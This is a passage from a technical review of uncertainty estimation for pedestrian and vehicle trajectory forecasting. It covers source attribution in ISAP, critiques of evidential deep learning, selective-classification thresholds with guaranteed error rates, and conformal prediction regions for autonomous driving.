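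A rule based on the lowest source can flag more familiar scenes than a single source's threshold does. If each source's threshold flags 5% of familiar scenes, the rule flags between 5% and 15%, and about 14% if the three flags are independent. Keeping the overall rate at 5% with independent flags would mean letting each source flag only about 1.7%, which would miss more unfamiliar scenes. The sources may also have different normal ranges. If social evidence is typically 500 and behaviour evidence typically 5,000, the social total will nearly always be the lowest. An engineer could correct for this by converting each total to its rank among familiar recordings and taking the lowest rank.

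The published tests provide little evidence of how often the average hides a source with little or no evidence. On fast vehicles, average total evidence was only 14.5% of its value on familiar vehicles. If the three sources normally had equal evidence, losing one could reduce the total by at most a third, so either several sources lost evidence together or one source normally supplies most of it. Neither situation resembles the second scene in the table.

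### How far to trust the labels

The split is useful only if "road" evidence falls because of the road. In the fast-vehicle test, behaviour evidence closely followed the training data, high at common speeds and low at high speeds. Road evidence also fell for fast vehicles, but social evidence changed less. Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest that speed is correlated with road type, since fast vehicles are often on wide, highway-like streets.

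Another possible explanation is that all three branches receive the vehicle's speed, so the road code can change with speed even on the same street. The rebuilding step doesn't prevent this, because only the behaviour branch rebuilds its input from its four-number code. The other two rebuild theirs from an earlier layer of 4,096 values, since four numbers can't hold enough detail for an image. The loss therefore doesn't require the four numbers in the road code to describe the road.

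The Boston test has a related problem, because a drop in road evidence could come from the roundabouts or from other differences between Boston and Singapore. Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, and lane widths, signs and driving habits also differ. Some of the Boston cases were on straight roads, because the description covers a whole scene rather than the vehicle's immediate surroundings. In the published example, road evidence was much lower at a roundabout than on a straight two-lane road in Singapore. Itkina and Kochenderfer do not report the three sources separately for the whole Boston test.

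No test made only the social context unfamiliar. The main published evidence for the social branch is one example of a fast vehicle in heavy traffic, where social evidence stayed fairly high. The published explanation is that the slow vehicles in the training data were often in heavy traffic too. This is plausible, but a branch that ignored other road users could produce the same result.

Changing one input at a time would be a better test. Distelzweig and colleagues did something similar for an ensemble's uncertainty in three example scenes. To imitate sensor failures, they deleted part of the vehicle's past track in two scenes and part of the lane information in the third. The forecasts became less accurate, and epistemic uncertainty was a useful sign of the change. In a similar test of ISAP, deleting lanes should lower only the road evidence, and adding a crowd to an empty street should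 lower only the social evidence.

### What an ensemble's uncertainty follows

Another way to look for the sources of uncertainty is to compute a single uncertainty score and check which features of the scene it rises with. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* for the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in SinD. Their score was the entropy of the positions predicted by an ensemble of five networks.

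The road user's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning had strong positive correlations with both error and uncertainty. Correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2 for features of the surrounding traffic, including the number of road users within 10 to 50 metres, how close they were and whether their paths were likely to conflict. A second analysis with random forests, which can find relationships that do not simply rise or fall, led to the same conclusion. The road user's current speed mattered most for uncertainty.

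The weak result for surrounding traffic may mean that other road users seldom make a forecast harder, or that the network makes little use of them. In the second case, its uncertainty could not respond to strange traffic either. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by Makansi and co-authors, who found that some forecasting networks consider only the past path of the road user being forecast. If a network ignores neighbouring road users, low uncertainty about social context is not evidence that its forecast is reliable.

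The strong result for speed is partly arithmetic. If the members' speed estimates differ by 5%, their predicted positions after three seconds differ by 1.5 metres for a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second and by 0.2 metres for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. A single threshold on the spread would therefore mostly withhold forecasts for fast vehicles and rarely withhold them for pedestrians. Shao and colleagues found that pedestrians had small errors and low uncertainty. But 0.2 metres can matter more at the kerb than 1.5 metres does along a lane, so pedestrians need their own threshold.

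Prediction error and uncertainty were higher for vehicles about to enter the intersection, on the first crosswalk or inside the intersection than for those following a lane before or after it. Both were also higher for vehicles that ran a red or yellow light. These comparisons can't separate the effect of road structure from that of behaviour, because drivers behave differently in different parts of an intersection.

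### Maps that the car draws itself

ISAP receives a finished map. Some newer systems build the map from sensor data while driving, and can get it wrong where the road is far away or a vehicle hides the lane lines. ISAP's road evidence measures how common a layout was in training, whereas map uncertainty measures how accurately the car has located the lanes. A car may accurately locate the lanes of a clearly visible roundabout even if that layout was rare in training, and may misplace those of an ordinary street when a parked lorry blocks its view.

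Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, examined when it helps to pass this second kind of uncertainty to the forecasting network. They forecast the recording car's own path over three seconds in nuScenes. The uncertainty helped mainly when the car's motion changed abruptly, for example from a straight road into a bend. In the 52% of cases with the steadiest motion, it raised the average error very slightly, from 0.347 to 0.349 metres. They therefore trained a small network to combine forecasts made with and without the map uncertainty, depending on how the car was expected to move.

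In *Uncertainty Matters*, Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) improved how the uncertainty itself is modelled. Earlier methods treated each point on a lane line separately, but a calibration error that shifts one point also shifts its neighbours. Their method estimates how the errors along a line are correlated. The table shows results for one type of map-drawing network, again on nuScenes. A miss means the best of six predicted paths ends more than 2 metres from the true position.

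| Map given to the forecasting network | Average error of the best path | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own map, no uncertainty | 0.379 m | 8.5% |
| Own map, separate uncertainty for each point | 0.366 m | 7.6% |
| Own map, linked uncertainty along each line | 0.342 m | 5.6% |
| True map | 0.336 m | 5.4% |

The gap between the first and last rows, about 11% of the average error, is a rough measure of how much error the imperfect map adds. Linked uncertainty removes most of it. This is an average over the whole test, so it does not identify the forecasts that the map made worse. *Uncertainty Matters* reports no score that does, but its method could supply one because it can draw many plausible versions of the same lane line. If an engineer ran the forecasting network on each version, the spread among the resulting forecasts would show how much of the uncertainty in that scene came from the map.

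*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) separates uncertainty about the position of map elements from uncertainty about their type. In its examples, forecasts based on sparse maps drifted past the edge of the road, and adding both kinds of uncertainty reduced this drift. Like the other map studies, it aims to improve the forecast and does not split the network's uncertainty about that forecast into parts.

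### Later attempts at attribution

Few later forecasting studies have divided uncertainty by source. One obstacle is that ISAP needs a fixed set of candidate paths so that it can count evidence for each, and Distelzweig and colleagues note that the best recent forecasting networks do not rank such a set. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) keeps CoverNet's fixed set and improves its uncertainty estimates with a Gaussian process and traffic rules. The method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty but does not trace either to behaviour, road structure or social context. *Vision* (2026), a paper on digital assistants, still cites ISAP as the closest precedent for its own analysis of the sources of uncertainty.

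A more general approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to measure how much each input contributes to the entropy of a single prediction. They did not test it on driving, but a made-up pedestrian example shows how it works. Suppose that the entropy of a crossing prediction is 1.00 bits with neither input, 0.70 with the pedestrian's motion alone, 0.90 with the road layout alone and 0.30 with both.

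Learning the motion first removes 0.30 bits, and learning it after the road layout removes 0.60, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The road layout removes 0.10 bits if learned first and 0.40 if learned second, an average of 0.25. The two values add up to the full drop of 0.70 bits. With three sources, the calculation averages over six orders. The method works for any model whose entropy an engineer can estimate with some inputs missing, so it does not need ISAP's special branches.

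But Shapley values divide up the model's predicted uncertainty, whether or not its confidence is justified. For the scooter rider with a crossing probability of 0.998, the entropy is only 0.02 bits. The method would show the rider's speed removing nearly all the uncertainty, even though that speed was absent from the model's training data. Ideally, ISAP's evidence would be low in this case.

Shapley values also work poorly when the sources of uncertainty are correlated. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) warns that SHAP, the most common version, assumes independent inputs and that its scores do not imply causes. In traffic, speed and road type are closely linked. To estimate the road's contribution, the calculation may combine a highway speed with a narrow residential street, a rare scene for which the network's output means little. ISAP has a similar problem,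 since its road evidence fell when only the speed was meant to be unfamiliar.

Trajectories add another complication because a forecast consists of many positions that depend on one another. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier method shows how each input affects both the uncertainty of the separate outputs and the dependence between them. This dependence matters for a pedestrian at a corner. Her predicted positions at one second and at three seconds may both be uncertain, but if she has turned by one second, she will almost certainly still be on the side street at three seconds.

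## Whether evidential scores measure what a model does not know

Evidential methods treat the evidence a network outputs as a measure of how much it has learned about a case. Since 2022, several groups have argued that a network can't learn to output the right amount of evidence from training, because the training data contain no correct amount to compare its output with.

### Two networks and a fair coin

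A recording shows whether a pedestrian crossed, so with many similar recordings an engineer can compare a predicted probability of 0.5 with the share of people who crossed. The recordings don't show how sure the network should have been about that 0.5. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that data showing this can't exist even in principle. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the usual way, a network would need a sample of true probabilities for the same case, and each case has only one.

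Suppose two networks predict the toss of a fair coin, and both output a probability of 0.5. The first has one unit of evidence for each side, which gives $u = 0.50$, and the second has 100, which gives $u = 0.01$. The table uses the evidential loss described for TrEP, with the penalty applied to all the evidence, as in the analysis by Bengs and colleagues.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Loss with evidence (1, 1) | Loss with evidence (100, 100) | Evidence per side with the lowest loss | Resulting $u$ |
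|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 48.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Without a penalty, more evidence always lowers the loss because it shrinks the variance term. With a penalty, the loss is lowest at an intermediate amount of evidence set by $\lambda$. The number of tosses does not enter the calculation, so if half of them are heads, this amount is the same after ten tosses as after ten million. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, which does not apply to evidence for the outcome that occurred, gives smaller amounts (24, 1.8 and 0.12 units per side) but the same pattern.

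Engineers choose $\lambda$ by hand. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, sets it to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. For the same coin, these settings would give a $u$ of 0.85 and 0.02, so a rule with TrEP's threshold of 0.6 would withhold the prediction at the first setting and keep it at the second.

### What the critics proved and measured

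Bengs and colleagues required that uncertainty fall as the data grow and vanish when the data are unlimited. They proved that a loss without a penalty fails the first requirement, because the network predicts no uncertainty however little data it has. They also argued that a large penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps the network uncertain even with unlimited data, while a small one makes it certain too soon.

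They then simulated coin tosses and measured the entropy of the best-fitting curve, from 0 for full certainty to 9.97 for a flat curve. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 with a $\lambda$ of 0.00001 and 9.96 with a $\lambda$ of 10. For a $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more, it fell steadily with more tosses, which seems to contradict the calculation above. But those entropies depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$, so the simulation probably counted the penalty once for the whole data set, whereas evidential networks add it for every training example. The simulation therefore shows how much $\lambda$ matters, but not how an evidential network's uncertainty changes with more data.

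Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, tested that directly. They also found a mistake in two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which treat the entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small values of $\lambda$ no longer holds. Shen and colleagues replaced it with a more exact result, for a family of losses that includes the one used in Posterior Networks. When the loss is at its lowest,

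$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p^*_k}{\lambda}$$

where $p^*_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. The total evidence is then $1/\lambda$ for every familiar case, however many examples the network has seen. When they trained image classifiers on larger and larger data sets, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

If the total evidence is the same for every familiar pedestrian, then $u$ is the same for someone who always crosses and someone who crosses half the time, so it can't be used to reject the predictions more likely to be wrong. The squared-error loss in TrEP, however, gives ambiguous pedestrians less evidence, which raises their $u$.

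*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compares evidential uncertainty with a reference: how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained separately on 100 training sets drawn from the same synthetic source. If an evidential network represents its uncertainty faithfully, its spread should match that variation. Without a penalty, the evidential spread was close to zero. With one, it was wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data, and no value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 made much difference. The reference depends on the choice of network and training method, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true uncertainty.

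They also examined evidential losses that average the probabilities before computing the error. For the coin, such a loss is the same with evidence (1, 1) and (100, 100), so training does not favor either. When they trained a network 40 times on the same data without a penalty, the evidence varied widely from run to run.

### Evidence based on density

Posterior Networks and ISAP avoid part of the problem because their density-based evidence stays low for an unfamiliar input if its code differs from those of familiar inputs.

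Shen and colleagues' experiments show that this condition can fail. They trained a Posterior Network that encoded each photograph as two numbers, then plotted the codes. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had put unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones. In their main comparison, the Posterior Network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of 0.92 for detecting unfamiliar images, against 0.93 for Sensoy and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, both scored 0.67. The Natural Posterior Network, a later density-based method, scored 0.20 on CIFAR-10 when they measured uncertainty by mutual information and 0.63 with another measure of spread.

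Density does not determine the total evidence either. The loss still pulls the total towards $1/\lambda$, which would be 100,000 for ISAP's penalty weight of 0.00001. ISAP's class counts also have a fixed sum, so recording ten times as many streets would not by itself raise the evidence for a familiar one. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) concludes that density-based uncertainty is unbounded or lacks a theoretical justification, but can at least rank predictions coherently.

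### Whether a ranking is enough

Most users of evidential learning do not need a score that faithfully measures what the model does not know. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. Similarly, Ruggieri and Pugnana require only that a score for rejecting errors rank cases by their expected loss. Some users now accept the criticism but keep the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of clicks on search results, uses evidential learning as a heuristic, adding a penalty and stopping training early to keep the network from becoming too certain.

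This is the strongest reply, but it works only if the ranking is the right one. Bengs and colleagues observe that a network's loss falls only slightly when it concentrates its belief about a fair coin, even with strong evidence that the coin is fair, but falls much more when the coin is heavily biased. A high $u$ can therefore mean either that the pedestrian is undecided or that the pedestrian is unfamiliar to the model. Mixing the two in one ranking does little harm if the rule withholds predictions in both cases, but it misleads an engineer who wants to find gaps in the training data.

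*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) argues that high uncertainty away from the training data is an intended effect of the penalty. But the penalty is applied only to training examples, so it raises uncertainty for an unfamiliar input, such as a scooter rider, only if the network happens to generalise that way.

A result from Hoarau limits what even a perfect evidential score could add. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same predicted distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the average probability implies. Suppose such a model gives two groups of pedestrians a 0.2 probability of crossing, with 2 units of evidence for one group and 200 for the other. One in five people in each group will cross. Once the probability is known, the amount of evidence does not help predict who crosses, so a rule that aims only to reduce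 errors should treat the groups alike. Evidence can improve error detection only where the model's probabilities are wrong, as they may be in an unfamiliar city.

Shen and colleagues' error-detection results provide little evidence on whether evidential scores have this advantage. With the highest probability as the score, nine methods, none of them an ordinary classifier, had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 to 0.86 on CIFAR-100.

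### One network instead of several

Itkina and Kochenderfer argue for evidential methods partly because they need only one pass through a network while the car is driving. This is a good argument for TrEP, which computes its uncertainty with a few extra additions and divisions, but a weaker one for ISAP, whose density models made it slower than five ordinary networks. A network's plain probability also needs only one pass, so speed alone does not justify replacing it.

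Shen and colleagues blame the method's failures on its use of a single trained network, since nothing in one network shows how the answer would change with different data. Their remedy keeps the single pass in the car:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary network on each.
2. Record how much the networks' predictions differ for each training example.
3. Train one evidential network to reproduce those differences, and install only that network.

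The method's epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as the training data grew, unlike that of the other evidential methods. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Sensoy and colleagues' method. Results improved as the number of networks rose from 5 to 100, so saving computation in the car requires much more training. Nobody appears to have tried the method on pedestrian prediction.

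### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Training a network to copy other networks still requires a definition of epistemic uncertainty, and researchers disagree about whether the usual one is consistent. A coin toss is usually called aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a particular model.

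Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose that people in a city either all wait for cars on streets without signals or all walk out, and that a crossing model trained only on streets with signals has one bit of uncertainty about which they do. Mutual information counts the whole bit as epistemic, because someone who knew the local habit would have no uncertainty. But the bit is not epistemic if the word means "removable by more data of the same kind", because extra recordings from streets with signals would never remove it. One recording from a street without signals would. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

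Young's results also make ensembles a less reliable standard for judging evidential scores. In one type of training, the networks in an ensemble converge on the same answer, so they stop disagreeing even though the uncertainty remains. In another, closer to how engineers usually train ensembles, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and the engineer sets its scale.

How much aleatoric and epistemic scores differ in practice seems to depend on the task. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes experiments in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, and epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric scores did. In the Shifts weather test, however, ensemble disagreement detected unfamiliar climates much better than total uncertainty did.

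*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by training one part of the network to predict its own errors and another to predict disagreement in the labels, with no trainable parameters shared between them. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two scores without making the predictions worse. A crossing model could use the same approach with the individual viewers' judgements in PIE and PSI. But the "epistemic" part would estimate error, which is also high for pedestrians who are undecided.

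*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide now. It contrasts a forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% with one whose estimate of 20% rests on little data.

### Choosing a threshold

An engineer can still use $u$ to rank predictions, choose a coverage, and set the threshold to match it. If a change in $\lambda$ multiplies all the evidence by ten, resetting the threshold for the same coverage keeps the same predictions. A fixed threshold such as 0.6 does not adjust to such changes, so it would not carry over to a retrained model or to another laboratory's network.

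| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Withholding the most uncertain tenth lowers the error rate | a ranking by likely error |
| Unfamiliar scenes score higher than familiar ones | a ranking by familiarity |
| A $u$ above 0.6 is too uncertain for any model | a quantity |
| New recordings have reduced the model's ignorance | a quantity |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from the road | quantities that are comparable across sources |
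| The chance that she will cross is below 1% | an accurate probability |

Even the last claim can depend on $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues' formula gives a pedestrian who never crosses $1/\lambda$ units of evidence for "not crossing" and none for "crossing". The predicted probability of crossing is then $1/(2+1/\lambda)$, which is 0.33 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.083 when it is 0.1 and 0.0098 when it is 0.01. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a car accepts "not crossing" only when the predicted probability of crossing is below 0.01, so it would never accept that prediction for this pedestrian when $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.1. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty does not impose this minimum probability.

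## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

TrEP's threshold of 0.6 does not guarantee any particular error rate. An engineer can instead choose an acceptable error rate and compute the threshold from held-out recordings. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of recordings to widen predictions until they contain the true outcome as often as required.

### The loosest threshold that meets a target

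Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained classifier and any score that ranks its predictions by confidence. The engineer chooses a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the method may fail to meet it. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the cases it keeps.
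3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from that count.
4. If the bound is below the target, loosen the threshold. Otherwise, tighten it. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

If a threshold keeps $n$ cases and $k$ of them are wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with so few errors would occur with probability only $\delta$. The method divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds it tries, because each try is another chance of getting few errors by luck.

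With $\delta$ at 5% and a single threshold, 10 errors among 200 kept cases give a bound of 8.3%, and 100 errors among 2,000 give a bound of 5.9%, although the observed error rate is 5% in both cases. A smaller held-out set therefore requires a stricter threshold to guarantee the same error rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 images, with $\delta$ at 0.1%, and tested them on another 5,000. For a target error rate of 5%, the rule kept 96% of the images, and the network misclassified 4.9% of those. For a target of 1%, it kept 79%, with an error rate of 0.9%.

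Pedestrian data sets are much smaller. If a model made no errors on Vinkestijn and You's 59 JAAD cases at four seconds, the bound on its error rate would still be 5%. A bound of 1% needs at least 299 kept cases without an error, and more if the engineer tries several thresholds. The cases must also be independent, so an engineer using PSI should count each pedestrian once, not every overlapping clip.

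To limit missed crossers, an engineer could apply the method to the "not crossing" predictions alone. The method can't improve a poor confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that if the confidence ranking is far from ideal, the bound the method reaches can be far from the target.

### Drawing a circle round the forecast

Conformal prediction keeps every forecast and adds a margin. Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out forecasts of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds and wants the margin to include the pedestrian's actual position 90% of the time. She sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. The margin is then a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast.

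The reasoning needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the errors. If the new case is drawn from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. In general, with $n$ held-out errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the radius is the error with rank

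$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a target of 99.5%, the rank would be 100, but there are only 99 errors. The method sets the radius to infinity when there is too little data for the target.

Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of true positions that fall inside the predicted region. In rejection, "coverage" means the share of predictions kept, so "containment" is a clearer name for the first meaning.

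The 90% is an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors, about 46% of such sets give a radius whose true containment is below 90%, usually by a few percentage points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests the standard method on 1,000 random splits of vehicle forecasts from nuScenes. The method met the average guarantee but often fell short for individual held-out sets. Taking the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th would give at least 90% containment for nine held-out sets in ten. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee already has this stronger form.

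A fixed radius can't pick out doubtful forecasts, because every forecast gets the same circle. Some versions divide each error by the model's own predicted spread, so uncertain forecasts get larger regions. A car could then reject forecasts whose regions are too large to be useful, but the 90% guarantee would no longer apply to the forecasts it kept. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), a paper on robot control, states this limit for its own regions, whose guarantee does not hold for a particular scene or for the updates the software accepts.

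### Covering a whole path

If the circle predicted for each moment contains the pedestrian 95% of the time, the circles together will contain the whole path less often, since the pedestrian could leave any one of them. The simplest correction divides the permitted failure rate among the moments. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) does this for paths of 20 moments. To contain the whole path 95% of the time, each circle may then fail only 0.25% of the time. With 2,000 held-out paths, each circle's radius is the fifth largest error at that moment.

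The correction is conservative because it adds up the failure probabilities at each time step as if the failures never overlapped. But a pedestrian who is outside the circle at two seconds is usually still outside it an eighth of a second later.

Giving each path a single score avoids this waste. Suppose other recordings show typical errors of 0.2 metres at one second, 0.4 at two and 0.6 at three. A forecast that is off by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 metres is off by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5 times the typical error, and its score is the largest of these, 1.5. If the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 2, the circles have radii of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, and together they contain 90% of whole paths. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a similar score because it gives tighter regions than splitting the failure rate. *Predictive Semantic Safety* also scores whole paths,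 and notes that the guarantee covers only the listed moments, not the time between them.

### Results for pedestrians and vehicles

Lindemann and colleagues first tested their circles on three simulated pedestrians. Of 500 test paths, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside the circles throughout, against a target of 95%. They then used the circles in a planner that steered a simulated car through an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 drives, and the target was at most five. The driving test was not a strict test of the theorem, because they calibrated for 30 planning steps although each drive had 60, and let the planner relax the safety limit when it could find no other solution.

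Real pedestrians' paths are harder to contain. In *eCP*, Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026) used the ETH/UCY recordings, which show pedestrians from above. Forecasts on these recordings usually reach 4.8 seconds ahead (*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, 2026). For a forecasting network called SocialVAE, a circle needed a radius of 3.4 to 3.8 metres to contain 95% of the paths. A circle that size around a person standing at the kerb would reach across most or all of the nearest lane, whether or not the person meant to cross.

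Their method shrinks the circles without retraining the network. It rotates the observed path by several angles, makes a forecast for each, rotates the forecasts back and averages them. This cancels errors that depend only on the scene's orientation. The radii fell to between 2.5 and 2.8 metres, while containment stayed at about 95%. For 99% containment, the radii fell from about 5 metres to about 4.

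Containment alone is a poor measure of whether a forecast is useful, because a conformal region can be correct as often as guaranteed and still be too large to drive around. On one of the same scenes, another network, TUTR, had 94% containment but needed a radius of 9.8 metres.

Chugh and Dorn applied the method to vehicles on German motorways. They measured each error relative to the predicted spread and used 685 held-out cases to set a separate cut-off for each future moment. With a target of 95%, the regions contained the true position 95.4% of the time for their ensemble and 95.7% for dropout. The ensemble's forecasts were more accurate, so its regions were narrower, averaging 2.11 metres wide compared with 2.61 for dropout. The guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to the whole path. The conditions were nearly ideal for the method, because the held-out and test drives came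 from the same set of recordings, made at six locations.

Conformal prediction did not make it easier to identify the worst forecasts from Chugh and Dorn's model. The method multiplies every prediction region at a given moment by the same factor, so the forecasts keep the same uncertainty ranking and a rejection rule would withhold the same ones.

### Crossing as a set of answers

For a yes-or-no question, conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of a circle. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes the guarantee that the set contains the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

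One common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the 90th smallest score among 99 held-out pedestrians is 0.7. The set for a new pedestrian then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If her probability of crossing is 0.15, the set contains only "not crossing". If it is 0.40, the set contains both answers, which gives the car no information and amounts to withholding the prediction. The set contains a single answer only when that answer's probability is above 0.7. TrEP's threshold of 0.6 usually requires almost exactly the same probability, but here the cut-off comes from data.

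The 90% includes sets with both answers, which are always correct. If 40% of pedestrians receive both answers, all the errors fall among the other 60%, so up to one in six of the single answers could be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method suits rejection better because it limits the error rate among the predictions the car uses.

No published study appears to apply conformal prediction to crossing intention. Ashayer and colleagues withhold a chosen share of predictions based on Mahalanobis distance, but their rule does not guarantee a maximum error rate for the rest.

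### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. A new city breaks this assumption, and in the Shifts benchmark it raised one network's average error by about a quarter. If errors follow a bell curve in each direction and all grow by a quarter, a circle that contained 90% of positions in the first city would contain only 77% in the second, and the engineer could not detect this drop from the calculation.

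An engineer can set the threshold of an OOD detector the same way as a radius. *Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) calibrates an ensemble's disagreement for a car that meets a crossing pedestrian. If the detector raises an alarm whenever disagreement exceeds the 95th smallest value among 99 familiar cases, it will wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar cases on average. The threshold does not guarantee how many unfamiliar cases the detector will catch.

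The car's own behaviour can also break the assumption. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how pedestrians move, which they consider roughly true of a cautious car. But a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or go depending on whether the car slows, as the child and adult in TrEP's test set seem to have done. If the car always yielded in the held-out recordings, they may be a poor guide to how pedestrians behave around a car that doesn't.

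*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for a robot moving through a simulated crowd of ten. The circles were meant to hold 95% of the time at each of five moments, so they should have held at all five together at least 75% of the time. Containment was 85% when the held-out data came from a simulation of people without the robot. It rose to 93% with the paper's own method, which simulates how people would react to the robot's current plan, recalibrates, and plans again.

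The guarantee held in both cases, but only because splitting the failure rate had left a wide margin. The same pedestrian simulator supplied both the calibration data and the test crowd, and Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap with real people. Better containment did not make the robot visibly safer. It reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs with their method and 99 with the fixed circles. The theory gives no guarantee for the crowd as a whole, because summing the 5% failure rate over ten people and five moments gives a bound of 250%.

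### Adjusting the margin while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption and corrects the margin from recent experience. Dixit and co-authors applied it to motion planning in 2023, and Huang and colleagues tested two versions. The usual rule changes the permitted failure rate after every forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $\alpha_t$ is the current setting, and $m_t$ is 1 if the last true position fell outside its region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and $\gamma$ at 0.05, one position outside its region cuts the setting from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the next region much larger. Each position inside its region then raises the setting by 0.25 percentage points, so 19 of them undo the cut.

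The rule guarantees that the average failure rate will approach the target over time, even if the traffic changes. With the settings above, the gap between the two is at most $20/T$ after $T$ forecasts, or 20 percentage points after 100 forecasts and one point after 2,000. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) relies on a similar guarantee. Its calibrated regions stayed above their 95% coverage target but were larger than the uncalibrated ones.

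A guarantee on the long-run average error rate may not protect the woman at the kerb. A car making two forecasts a second would make about six before reaching her, and all six could be wrong without violating the guarantee. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the more cautious adaptive version contained 91% of paths in a crowd of ten. With only five people to learn from, containment fell below the 75% floor in a notable number of runs. When the robot replanned at every step, containment rose to 96%, but its average trip took 13.0 seconds, compared with 11.3 with fixed circles.

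### Groups hidden by the average

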